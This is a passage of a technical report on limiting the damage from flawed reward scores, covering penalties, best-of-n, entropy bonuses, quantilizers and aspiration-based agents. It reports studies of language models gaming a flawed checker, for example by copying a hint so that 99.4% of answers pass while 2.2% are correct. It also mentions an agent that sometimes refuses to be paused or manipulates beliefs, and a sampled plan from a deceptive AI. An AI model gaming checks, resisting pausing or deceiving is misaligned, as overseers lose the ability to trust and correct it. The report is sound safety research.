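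Light-tailed errors are not sufficient either. Suppose true values are standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 for plans whose true value is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. But the highest scores come from mediocre plans with large positive errors, so the average true value tends to 0 as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence between error and true value explains why true quality fell under strong optimization in earlier experiments, even though reward models look light-tailed.

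A designer can rule out a heavy upper tail in the score by bounding the score, which a pass/fail test does automatically. But this doesn't bound the harm, because a submission that passes the tests and erases a disk still scores 1.

### Chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from the variance bound. They call a score a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. The proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount in states that the base policy rarely visits.

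Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base averages. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. The policy can raise the average error by at most √χ², so

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

If proxy scores are normally distributed, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises the average proxy score by 1.75 standard deviations at a χ² of 9. With r = 0.9, the guaranteed true gain is about 0.5 standard deviations. With r = 0.8, it is slightly negative, so the quantilizer isn't guaranteed to do better than the base.

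Laidlaw and colleagues' second change is to compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, whereas the usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state. In one of their tasks, a simulated controller gives insulin to diabetes patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on cost. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step seems close to the base policy when individual actions are compared, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

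They tested both changes on five tasks. The table shows median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
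| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | same as on actions |

Every penalty prevented the worst of the hacking. Penalizing visits instead of actions helped in all four tasks where the two differ. Replacing KL with χ² mattered less. It made three of the five results for action penalties slightly worse, and the chatbot's improvement of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between the KL runs. It improved the results for visit penalties in all four tasks, but by a large margin only in the grid. The table reports each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward, a choice a designer could not make in practice. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² penalties on visits worked well over a wider range of strengths.

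Some methods train a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a χ² penalty for this setting. One of its lemmas resembles the variance bound, with an error that grows as the square root of 1 + 2χ². *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) explains that the amount of data such methods need depends on how well the data cover one good policy, while the standard method needs data that cover every policy. The 2024 method requires the designer to know this coverage in advance to get comparable rates, and the 2026 method removes that requirement.

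### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n* sampling is an easy way to cap the density ratio for a language model. It draws n answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base model, so its expected harm is at most n times the base model's, however flawed the score is.

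Best-of-10 thus has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. If no two answers tie, its answer beats 91% of the base model's answers on average, compared with 95% for the quantilizer. A variant draws n answers and picks at random among the best k, which lowers the cap to n/k. Picking from the best 10 of 100 comes very close to the quantilizer but takes ten times as much computation as best-of-10.

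The cap reduces reward only slightly. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the most reward that any policy can earn at a given KL divergence, for a summarizing task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to that limit at every n they tried, up to 10,000, while three standard training algorithms fell well short of it. But reaching the limit at high KL took a lot of computing, because it required nearly 10,000 answers to each question.

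A cap of n offers little protection when n is large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model and used a reward model to choose among them. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of hard reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Their remedy is *pessimistic scoring*, which lowers the score of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. On an unfamiliar answer the network predicts badly, and they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. The table shows accuracy at its peak and at n = 512:

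| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Hard reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The method in the last column ignores the reward model and picks the most typical-looking answer. Surprisingly, it did best on the two harder tests. The network was trained only on grade-school mathematics, so the reward model probably did more harm than good on those two. Typicality is a good guide when the base model usually gives sensible answers, but pessimistic scoring would not catch a cheat that the base model often produces.

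Yu and colleagues contrast their method with Huang and colleagues' 2025 version of best-of-n, which rejects some high-scoring draws to keep the distribution of chosen answers near the base. They say Huang's method has strong guarantees but is too conservative, because it penalizes all unusual answers equally, including the good ones.

Another common remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this removes errors that are independent between the models, but not errors they share. Models built on the same base model are likely to share some errors.

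### KL penalties against cheating

With a pass/fail score, the softmax formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. An ideal KL-penalized policy therefore has the same ratio of passing cheats to correct answers as the base policy. So do a quantilizer and best-of-n, if they break ties at random.

Actual training can do far worse than the ideal. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, had a small language model replace digits in a sequence. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. They first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed the check. If the model had reproduced that mixture, the ideal policy would have been correct about half the time. Instead, after 20 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, 99.4%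 of the model's answers to test questions passed the check and only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues trace this to the fact that all answers share the same network weights. An update that favours passing answers can favour copying more than solving, and the more the model copies, the more strongly copying influences the next update. They also prove that no method using only the policy and the checker's verdicts, including KL penalties and entropy bonuses, can guarantee fewer cheats without losing correct answers. The training record would look the same if the cheats and the correct answers were swapped, so any rule that helps in one case hurts in the other. Independent checks of some answers provide the missing information. When the researchers audited a quarter of the passing answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of answers were correct.

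The impossibility result concerns guarantees, and a penalty may still work if the base favours honest answers. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a KL penalty to preserve a reference *persona*, the character a model adopts in response to its instructions. With this penalty, the rate of reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every set of instructions they tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains. This is the strongest recent result for a KL penalty, and it suggests that the choice of reference behaviour matters a great deal.

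Another way to keep a reward model accurate, besides staying close to a base, is to steer training towards regions where small changes to the network's weights barely change the reward. Reward models tend to be more accurate in such regions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this method did better than a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments, including one in which the model would otherwise have learned to fool an AI judge.

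### Entropy bonuses in language-model training

During reinforcement learning, a language model's entropy often falls to near zero, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. The model then gives nearly the same answer every time, so sampling from it provides little hedge. Adding an entropy bonus to prevent this has helped little in language models, though it helps a good deal in robotics and games.

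Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, blames the list of actions. A language model picks each token from a list of a hundred thousand or more, and almost all of them are wrong at any given point. A bonus that pulls towards uniform therefore pulls mostly towards nonsense. Shen proves that a bonus of weight λ can cost up to about

λ × (length of the answer) × log(number of tokens)

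in reward when only one answer is right. With 3,000 steps and 100,000 tokens, this comes to about 34,500λ. If a correct answer earns 1, λ would have to be below 0.00003 for the bound to guarantee anything. That is a worst case, but a simulation with 100,000 actions showed the same tendency. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal and did not help when five or fewer were.

Shen trained models on mathematics problems using a standard algorithm, with and without the entropy bonus, and compared them on six tests. The bonus raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 45.2% for one model and from 61.6% to 62.5% for another. Shen's own version, which calculates entropy only over the model's more probable tokens, leaving out the bottom quarter or third, and adjusts the bonus's weight during training, reached averages of 46.8% and 64.4%. Leaving out the less probable tokens moves the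 base distribution away from uniform and towards the tokens to which the model already gives higher probability.

The right weight for an entropy bonus is also hard to find. The report on *Magistral* (2025), a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes two runs of a small model with the same bonus. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the training data contained only mathematics, and rose out of control when the data also included code. The developers dropped the bonus and instead raised the limit on how much a single update can increase a token's probability. The higher limit keeps entropy up by letting rare tokens become more common.

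Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, had more success with a bonus that applies only when entropy falls below its starting level. Their model's entropy stayed near that level, and the model did better on a mathematics competition than one trained without the bonus. But higher entropy did not reliably go with better results. Across seven tests, its correlation with average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on coding to 0.63 on following instructions.

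Before training, the model in this experiment gave clearly higher probability to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Ordinary training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap. A small entropy bonus reduced this overconfidence, and a negative bonus made it worse. A model that puts less probability on its wrong answers is easier to protect by sampling, but the experiment measured mistakes in mathematics, not exploits of a faulty score.

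No published study appears to have varied an entropy bonus in a language model and measured the effect on reward hacking. In the nearest study, *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a model on human preferences, varying how closely each was held to the original, and then trained all three against a set of learned reward models. The copy held closest suffered the most damage from hacking, scoring 145.8 on their measure, compared with 43.0 and 31.1 for the others. They attribute this to low entropy.

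The data do not support that explanation. The three copies had almost identical entropies before the second stage, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the closest copy gained a little entropy during that stage. The same setting controlled closeness in the first stage and penalty strength in the second, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. With only three copies, the observed order of damage would also occur by chance one time in six.

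## How does a planner randomize among actions that are good enough?

With an entropy bonus, the designer has to guess the weight, and Mistral's two runs showed that a weight can behave very differently on different sets of tasks. The designer can instead set a minimum expected reward and have the agent randomize as much as that minimum allows. *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006) studied this problem for security patrols. In its example, unmanned aircraft watch over food convoys in a crisis region while a hidden attacker studies the aircraft's habits. The attacker may know an aircraft's policy and position, so only the random draw stays secret. The reward for surveying the region is correct, and the aircraft randomize only to be unpredictable, but the same mathematics applies when randomization is a hedge against a misspecified reward.

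### From a threshold to a softmax

For a single decision, the agent maximizes its entropy H(π) subject to

Σ π(a) r(a) ≥ Emin,

where Emin is the required expected reward. The standard method puts a price λ on the constraint and maximizes

H(π) + λ (Σ π(a) r(a) − Emin).

Dividing by λ and dropping the constant leaves Σ π(a) r(a) + (1/λ) H(π), which is the maximum-entropy objective with β = λ. The solution is again a softmax policy, with β set so that the expected reward equals Emin. With scores of 1 and 0, a threshold of 0.9 gives the 90/10 choice and a β of 2.2. If choosing uniformly at random already meets the threshold, β is 0. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proves the same equivalence for tasks with many steps.

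A threshold is easier to choose than a weight, but it is still a demand on the proxy. For the ten plans from the start of the report, where nine score 9 and the flawed one scores 10, it works out as follows:

| Required average score | β | Chance of the flawed plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 or less | 0 | 10% | −1.9 |
| 9.5 | 2.2 | 50% | −45.5 |
| 9.9 | 4.4 | 90% | −89.1 |

The lower rows result from the high average score that the policy must reach, not from entropy. Only the flawed plan scores above 9, so any policy that averages 9.5 must take it at least half the time. A policy could average 9 without ever taking the flawed plan, but the highest-entropy policy with that average takes it one time in ten.

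Chirra and colleagues also show that someone who knows such a policy exactly can work out how its reward ranks all possible policies, for any threshold above what a uniform policy would earn. In a single decision, this follows because the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is β times the difference in their rewards. This is a problem for a patrol that needs to keep its objective secret. It also limits the hedge, because the policy preserves every mistake in the proxy's ranking.

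Paruchuri and colleagues measured a patrol's entropy by adding up the entropy of its choices in each state, weighted by how often the aircraft visits that state. This sum is concave in the visit frequencies, so maximizing it is a convex optimization problem. Paruchuri and colleagues took it to be neither convex nor concave, and therefore believed that no fast method could guarantee finding the maximum. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) presents a polynomial-time method for the closely related problem of maximizing the entropy of the agent's whole path.

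Their fastest shortcut was to blend the best policy with a uniform one in whatever proportion meets the threshold. The blend is a worse hedge than the softmax. Suppose three plans score 10, 9 and 0, and the average score must be at least 9. The blend chooses them with probabilities of 82%, 9% and 9%, and the softmax with 52%, 42% and 6%. The softmax relies much less on the top plan because it shifts probability mostly to the plan that scores nearly as well.

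In ten simulated patrols, three of the four methods reached the highest possible entropy when the threshold was about half the best achievable reward, so the most random patrol earned about half as much as the best one. When the threshold equaled the best achievable reward, the policy was deterministic.

### Aiming for a value instead of a minimum

Setting a threshold on reward still assumes that more reward is better. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, drops that assumption. Its agents get measurements, such as a temperature or a number of apples, and an aspiration for what the expected total should be. For example, a system that manages the climate might be asked to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

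Randomizing lets the agent reach an expected total that no single available action gives. If the expected total should be 21, and the only actions available are worth 18 and 26, the agent takes the second with probability 3/8, because 18 × 5/8 + 26 × 3/8 = 21. This has little to do with hedging, since the agent could take an action worth exactly 21 every time if there were one.

An agent can achieve almost any average outcome by randomizing between extremes, but this would be very dangerous. *Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* gives the example of an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate. The agent could randomize between causing an ice age and setting off a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds chosen so that the expected temperature is exactly right.

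The project's basic algorithm therefore looks for intermediate actions. It first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still reach after each action. It then gives each action a target, which is the aspiration if the action can reach it and otherwise the nearest reachable value. Finally, it picks one action whose target is no higher than the aspiration and one whose target is no lower, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make their average target equal the aspiration.

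Suppose an agent at home should buy 2.5 apples on average. The market sells packs of three, and the agent can buy one or two packs:

| Action | Expected apples it can lead to | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the market | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take public transport, which arrives too late one time in three | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If the algorithm picks walking and staying at home, the agent walks with probability 5/6 and then buys one pack. If it picks public transport and staying at home, the agent always takes public transport. Its target of 2.5 apples is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if it reaches the market, it aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75 apples. It therefore buys the second pack with probability 1/4. On average it comes home with 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples.

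This rescaling preserves the average at every step, which is the core of the proof that the agent will meet any feasible aspiration on average if its model of the world is correct. An average guarantee suits a household that shops every week and keeps a few spare apples, because the misses even out, but it is less suitable for a one-off task. The guarantee also covers only the number of apples. A random choice between an ice age and a greenhouse meets its aspiration too, so any safety has to come from how the agent picks its candidate actions.

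### One free action and several that balance it

Heitzig and three co-authors extend the method to several measurements in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Before it acts, the planner finds a few reference policies whose expected totals surround the aspiration. For one measurement it needs two policies, one on each side. For two measurements it needs three, whose totals form the corners of a triangle, and for d measurements it needs d + 1. In each state, the planner then

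- draws one *free* action from the full list of actions, by any procedure the designer likes, including a random one,
- draws one *balancing* action for each reference policy, from the actions that can move the expected total from the aspiration towards that policy's corner,
- gives each of these candidates a target region, by shifting the aspiration to where the action can reach it and shrinking it if necessary, and
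- chooses the candidates' probabilities so that the average stays within the aspiration and the free action is as likely as possible.

The last step is a *linear program*, a standard kind of problem in which both the constraints and the quantity to maximize are weighted sums. For example, suppose the agent should end up with 4 apples and 4 pears on average and makes only one purchase. Its free draw is a crate of 6 apples and 3 pears. The balancing actions are to buy nothing, 12 apples or 12 pears. The best solution is

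| Candidate | Probability | Apples added to the average | Pears added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed crate (free) | 2/3 | 4 | 2 |
| Nothing | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 apples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 pears | 1/6 | 0 | 2 |

The crate cannot be any likelier, because at 2/3 it already supplies all 4 apples.

An aspiration that is a range gives the planner more freedom than a single value. In the earlier example with actions worth 18 and 26, suppose that 26 is the free action and any average from 19 to 23 is acceptable. The free action's probability can then rise from 3/8 to 5/8. The planner can also narrow the target range for each candidate action, which gives it more freedom in its present choice but less in later ones. The paper therefore suggests a schedule that narrows the original range evenly until it reaches a single value.

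A measurement can also record whether an event happens. A designer might require at least a 95% chance of delivery and at most a 1% chance of a crash, and the planner would treat the pair as an ordinary aspiration. This handles harms that the designer anticipates and can model, while the random draw is meant to hedge against the others.

### Scoring candidates for safety

The agent need not draw its candidates evenly. The paper proposes several safety criteria, such as how far an action departs from what a person would do, or how much disorder the agent could cause from the state it leads to. A weighted sum of these criteria gives each action a loss L(a), and the agent draws each candidate with probability proportional to

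exp(−β L(a)).

This rule, called a *softmin*, is a softmax with the sign reversed, so that low losses are likelier.

Heitzig's team also suggests a way to set β, which is to fix the odds between the actions with the lowest and highest losses. If the odds should be ten to one,

β = log 10 / (highest loss − lowest loss).

For losses of 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6, β is 2.30/0.5 = 4.6. The probabilities are in the ratio 1 : 0.316 : 0.1, or 71%, 22% and 7%.

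As with any softmax, the odds limit the expected harm, here to at most ten times that of choosing uniformly at random. But a uniform choice is a much less trustworthy baseline than human behaviour.

Fixing the odds also makes the agent insensitive to the size of a danger. If only two actions are available, it takes the worse one 1 time in 11, whether that action would cause a scratch or an explosion. A single terrible option also weakens the agent's preferences among the rest. If a fourth action with a loss of 50 is added to the list above, β falls to 0.046, and the odds between the actions with losses of 0.1 and 0.6 fall from ten to one to almost even. A designer could prevent this by first discarding the actions with the highest losses, and the team suggests filtering by one criterion before drawing by another.

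### Why not take the safest action?

If the agent has a safety score, the team's main reason for not simply minimizing it is that the score may be wrong too. Its designers may have forgotten some aspect of safety, and an agent that minimized the score would then exploit the omission, just as a maximizer exploits an error in a reward. Minimizing the score may also leave only one or two possible actions, particularly near the end of a task, with no room for other criteria. Many team members also have the intuition that randomization tends to make an agent safer.

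They illustrate the danger with an agent that should have 14 apples after a week. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six. Two apples a day would do it. To discourage extreme behaviour, the team tried two simple scores. One penalizes an action if the remaining target is then close to the limit of what the agent could still achieve. The other penalizes large harvests and large meals directly. An agent that minimizes these scores behaves as follows:

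| Score | Apples harvested on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Distance of the target from the middle of what is achievable | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Size of the day's harvest or meal | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of the two | 6, 4, 2, 1, then 0 or 1 a day until it has 14 |

Both scores are meant to make the agent act moderately, but one makes it rush and the other makes it delay until it has to rush. Even when the two scores are added together, the agent starts with the largest possible harvest. The paper attributes these failures to scoring only one step ahead, and proposes criteria that take later actions into account.

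A softmin draw reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On the first day, every action from eating six apples to harvesting six is compatible with the goal. With ten-to-one odds and the first score, the agent harvests six apples about 17% of the time instead of always. Harvesting six is still the most likely action because it has the best score. The agent also eats six apples about 1.7% of the time, which the minimizer would never do, and it then has to find 20 apples in six days.

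### Is a random adequate action safe?

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* argues that choosing at random among adequate actions is a safety measure, because a random action "is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". This is plausible if harmful actions are rare and an optimizer would seek them out, but the paper makes the claim by analogy with quantilizers and gives no proof. A quantilizer's bound on harm starts from behaviour known to do little harm, while the planner's freely chosen action can be anything the agent is able to do. Whether harmful actions are rare in that larger set depends on the environment, and Heitzig, who co-wrote the paper, has doubted that unsafe plans are rare enough.

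The balancing actions create a further weakness. With a single measurement, the two reference policies are the ones that minimize and maximize it. If no milder action can balance the free one, the agent has to use one of these policies, and may take exactly the action a maximizer would. The balancing also applies only to what the designer measures, so if the crate of fruit is stolen, buying pears does not make up for the theft.

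The published tests do not show whether the method reduces harm, because they did not measure harm. In the paper's experiments on random ten-step decision trees, the number of attempts needed to find reference policies grew only in proportion to the number of measurements, which is good evidence that the method is fast. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, an earlier version that learns by trial and error, showed promise at reaching its target in simple one-step choices but fell short in more complex settings. SatisfIA planned to run its agents in gridworlds designed to test AI safety, but no results comparing their harm with a maximizer's appear to have been published.

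*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects satisficers, which take the first action above a threshold, and quantilizers to perform much worse than ordinary agents, because they restrict planning everywhere, even where the score is accurate. It therefore does not expect their benefits to justify the lost performance. This objection has less force against aspirations when the user wants a fixed amount. A household that needs 21 apples loses nothing if its agent doesn't buy 500. The objection applies fully to tasks such as curing a disease or finding bugs, where more is better and a modest target means giving up some of the possible benefit.

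In Heitzig's later work with Ram Potham, the agent again has a score to raise. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), it softly maximizes a measure of how much power people have. The paper reports desirable behaviour in a gridworld but lists possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused. It calls for tests in large, safety-critical environments with real people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes the probability of an action proportional to 2 to the power of β times its long-run score in bits, so at β = 1 each extra bit doubles the odds. Its reason for limiting β is that the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. A low β guards against such errors but makes the agent more likely to take actions that the measure correctly rates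 as disempowering. The paper offers no formula for the best compromise.

### Random actions and predictable outcomes

SatisfIA hopes that its agents will be safer and "maybe also more predictable", but entropy makes an agent harder to anticipate, and Paruchuri and colleagues maximized it for that reason. *Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* acknowledges this problem when it objects to choosing randomly between extreme actions at every step, partly because the agent's behaviour would fluctuate more.

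The conflict is milder if the agent randomizes how it reaches a result rather than the result itself. In the harvesting example, many different daily harvests add up to exactly 14 apples in a week, so the agent can vary its daily harvest without putting the total in doubt. If it instead draws between actions worth 18 and 26, the total has a standard deviation of 3.9. The team proposes favouring actions that keep this variance low, as long as the agent does not minimize it outright. But even when the total is steady, outcomes can differ greatly in ways nobody measures, and the random draw is supposed to guard against those differences.

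Randomness also makes an agent harder to test. If it takes some harmful action 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that a hundred trials in the same situation will miss it. An explicit planner has an advantage over a trained network here, because a variant of the algorithm calculates the probability of every action before it draws one. An overseer could read the full list and remove a harmful action before the agent takes it, if they recognized it as harmful.

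## Can a random draw still be catastrophic?

If no overseer recognizes a harmful action, it stays in the draw, and an agent that draws often enough will eventually take it. Suppose the chance is one in a million for each decision. Over a million independent decisions, the chance of taking the action at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If each decision independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over three million decisions is about 95%. To keep the risk over a million decisions down to 1%, the chance per decision would have to be about one in 100 million.

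### Many decisions

An agent that makes more decisions has more chances to cause a disaster, whether or not it randomizes. This is true of people and of maximizers, whose top-scored plan may be flawed in any decision. If the harm from each decision depends on that decision alone, repetition does not weaken the quantilizer's bound. At q = 0.1, the agent's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution in each decision, and therefore at most ten times in total over the same number of decisions. But software can make far more decisions than people do. An agent that makes 1,000 times as many could cause up to 10,000 times as much expected harm.

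The bound weakens when harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, each of which people take one time in ten, so they complete the whole plan one time in a million. If each step has the highest score when its turn comes, an agent that quantilizes every step separately with q = 0.1 takes all six with certainty. Each step can multiply the density ratio by up to ten, so six steps can multiply it by up to a million. MIRI reports that Taylor's paper includes a warning that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

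A designer could compensate by making each step less selective. q has to be about 0.68 at each step to keep the total factor at ten over six steps, and about 0.98 to do so over 100 steps. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a step with q = 0.98 averages 5.1, compared with 5 for plain imitation.

The alternative is to quantilize over whole plans. With q = 0.1, a plan that people complete one time in a million has at most a one in 100,000 chance of being chosen, however many steps it has. Best-of-n sampling can approximate this, but the agent must be able to score a plan before carrying it out, and the plan must include what to do if something unexpected happens.

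### Quantilal control

Quantilal control extends the quantilizer to tasks with many steps without letting the factors multiply. It compares the share of time that the agent spends in each state with the share that a reference policy, such as a person's, spends there. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − η × (largest ratio of the two shares),

where η is the most hidden harm that the reference policy does on average. The second term is the worst case, in which all the hidden harm lies in the state that the agent visits disproportionately often.

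Suppose a warehouse robot can divide its time freely among three work areas. On average, people do at most 0.1 units of hidden harm per minute.

| Area | Reward per minute | People's share of time | Robot's share of time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| B | 8 | 18% | 90% | 5 |
| C | 4 | 80% | 0% | 0 |

The robot earns 8.2 per minute and does at most 0.5 of hidden harm (5 × 0.1), so its guarantee is 7.7, compared with 4.7 for people. If it spent 20% of its time in area A, it would earn 8.4, but the largest ratio would rise to 10 and the guarantee would fall to 7.4. The robot's harm per minute stays within the same limit however long it works.

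The best policy usually has to randomize, unlike an ordinary optimal policy. An algorithm can find it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. However, the method assumes that the agent knows how its environment responds to actions, that there are finitely many states, and that hidden harm is never negative and depends only on the state. If harm depends on a sequence of steps, as in the six-step plan, the state has to include a record of the steps so far. With ten options per step, there are a million possible records after six steps. If the time shares discount the future, the guarantee also gives little weight to a disaster that happens late.

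### Many copies

A million copies of an agent that each make one decision run the same 63% risk as one agent that makes a million, provided they draw independently. Identical maximizers facing the same task all succeed or all fail together. Suppose the task has ten plans, one of them is flawed, and the top-scored plan is no more likely to be flawed than the others:

| How a million copies choose | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail | Average number of failures |
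|---|---|---|---|
| All take the top-scored plan | 10% | 10% | 100,000 |
| Each draws separately | almost 100% | almost 0 | 100,000 |
| All use the result of one draw | 10% | 10% | 100,000 |

The average is the same in every row, so the best method depends on how the harm adds up. If a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, separate draws make the disaster almost certain. If the copies run a million small delivery businesses, customers can probably cope with 100,000 failures much more easily than with a million at once, so separate draws are better.

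A shared draw also helps when the top-scored plan is especially likely to be flawed. If that plan has a 50% chance of being flawed, identical maximizers all fail half the time, while copies that share a draw still all fail only 10% of the time. To share a draw, the copies would need a common random number and the same list of plans. An attacker who learned the number could predict what every copy would do.

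### Harms that the score leaves out

Under an entropy bonus, the chance of the harmful action depends on the proxy score. Suppose one plan scores 10 and is safe, and another scores 9 and does serious harm that the score leaves out. A maximizer never takes the harmful plan, but a softmax policy takes it 27% of the time at β = 1 and 0.7% of the time at β = 5, so here the randomness causes the harm. If the score included a 20-point penalty for the harm, the softmax policy at β = 1 would take that plan less than once in a billion draws.

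An experiment by Eysenbach and Levine shows how this works over many steps. A simulated agent had to cross a flat area from near the top left corner to the bottom right, with a large penalty for entering red regions. The policy it learned with an entropy bonus varied its movements very little while passing the red regions and more in the second half of the journey. The researchers then added an L-shaped obstacle that had been absent in training. The maximum-entropy policy often got around it, while a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning always hit it. Adding random noise to the ordinary policy's movements could also get the agent around the obstacle, but the noise also sent it into the red regions.

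Maximum-entropy learning is therefore safer than adding the same noise everywhere, at least for dangers that the reward includes. The agent avoided the red regions because the reward included a penalty for entering them. If the designers had forgotten that penalty, training would not have reduced the policy's entropy there. The designers had left out the new obstacle, but it only blocked the agent's way, so it was not a test of whether random movement avoids an unlisted hazard that the agent could pass through while still collecting its reward.

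A quantilizer can avoid some harms that its objective doesn't list, because the base distribution contains information about them. MIRI gives the example of an agent with the goal of curing cancer. Making people die of some other illness first would lower cancer rates, so that plan might score highly on a carelessly designed objective. People almost never choose such plans, so a quantilizer is unlikely to either. This protection covers only harms that people avoid. Engineers in the 1950s routinely added lead to petrol, and a quantilizer based on their choices would have done so too.

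### When the good-looking plans are dangerous

Randomization works best when dangerous plans are rare among those the agent would accept. How rare they are can depend on the cut-off. Suppose an agent draws from 1,000 equally likely plans. Of these, 900 score 5 and are worth 5, 90 score 8 and are worth 8, and ten score 10 but are worth −10.

| Fraction q | What the agent draws from | Average true value |
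|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 1,000 plans | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 90 good plans and 10 harmful ones | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 40 good plans and 10 harmful ones | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 harmful plans | −10 |

With a large q, the agent mostly draws mediocre plans, and with a very small q it draws only harmful ones. The designer could instead let the agent draw from all plans that score within a set percentage of the best score. This keeps out mediocre plans more reliably, but can easily leave only harmful ones. In the example, a 20% margin gives an average of 6.2, while a 10% margin gives −10.

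If the 90 plans that score 8 were harmful too, every plan with a score above 5 would do damage, so no cut-off would help and the designer would need a better score. Heitzig prefers explicit safety criteria to a uniform draw because unsafe plans may be common.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely. It claims that if we knew only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. *The murderous shortcut* concludes that if most of the plans that meet a specification are unsafe, quantilizers are not enough for safety.

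The claim concerns all plans that anyone could write, which is a far worse base distribution than human behaviour. A coffee-making plan drawn at random from that set might well involve something terrible, but one drawn from the plans of a café's staff would not. A human base distribution helps less with superhumanly ambitious goals, because people hardly ever achieve them. Suppose one human attempt in a billion would genuinely succeed, and another one in a billion would count as a success while causing a disaster. A quantilizer selective enough to sample only attempts that count as successes would then cause the disaster half the time.

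*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes how a random draw could be catastrophic with a language model that imitates people. A designer asks the model for the plans of a good and extremely capable biologist, and keeps the best of many samples. The more samples the designer takes, the further the best one may be from anything a real biologist would write. With enough samples, the model might produce the plan of a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist.

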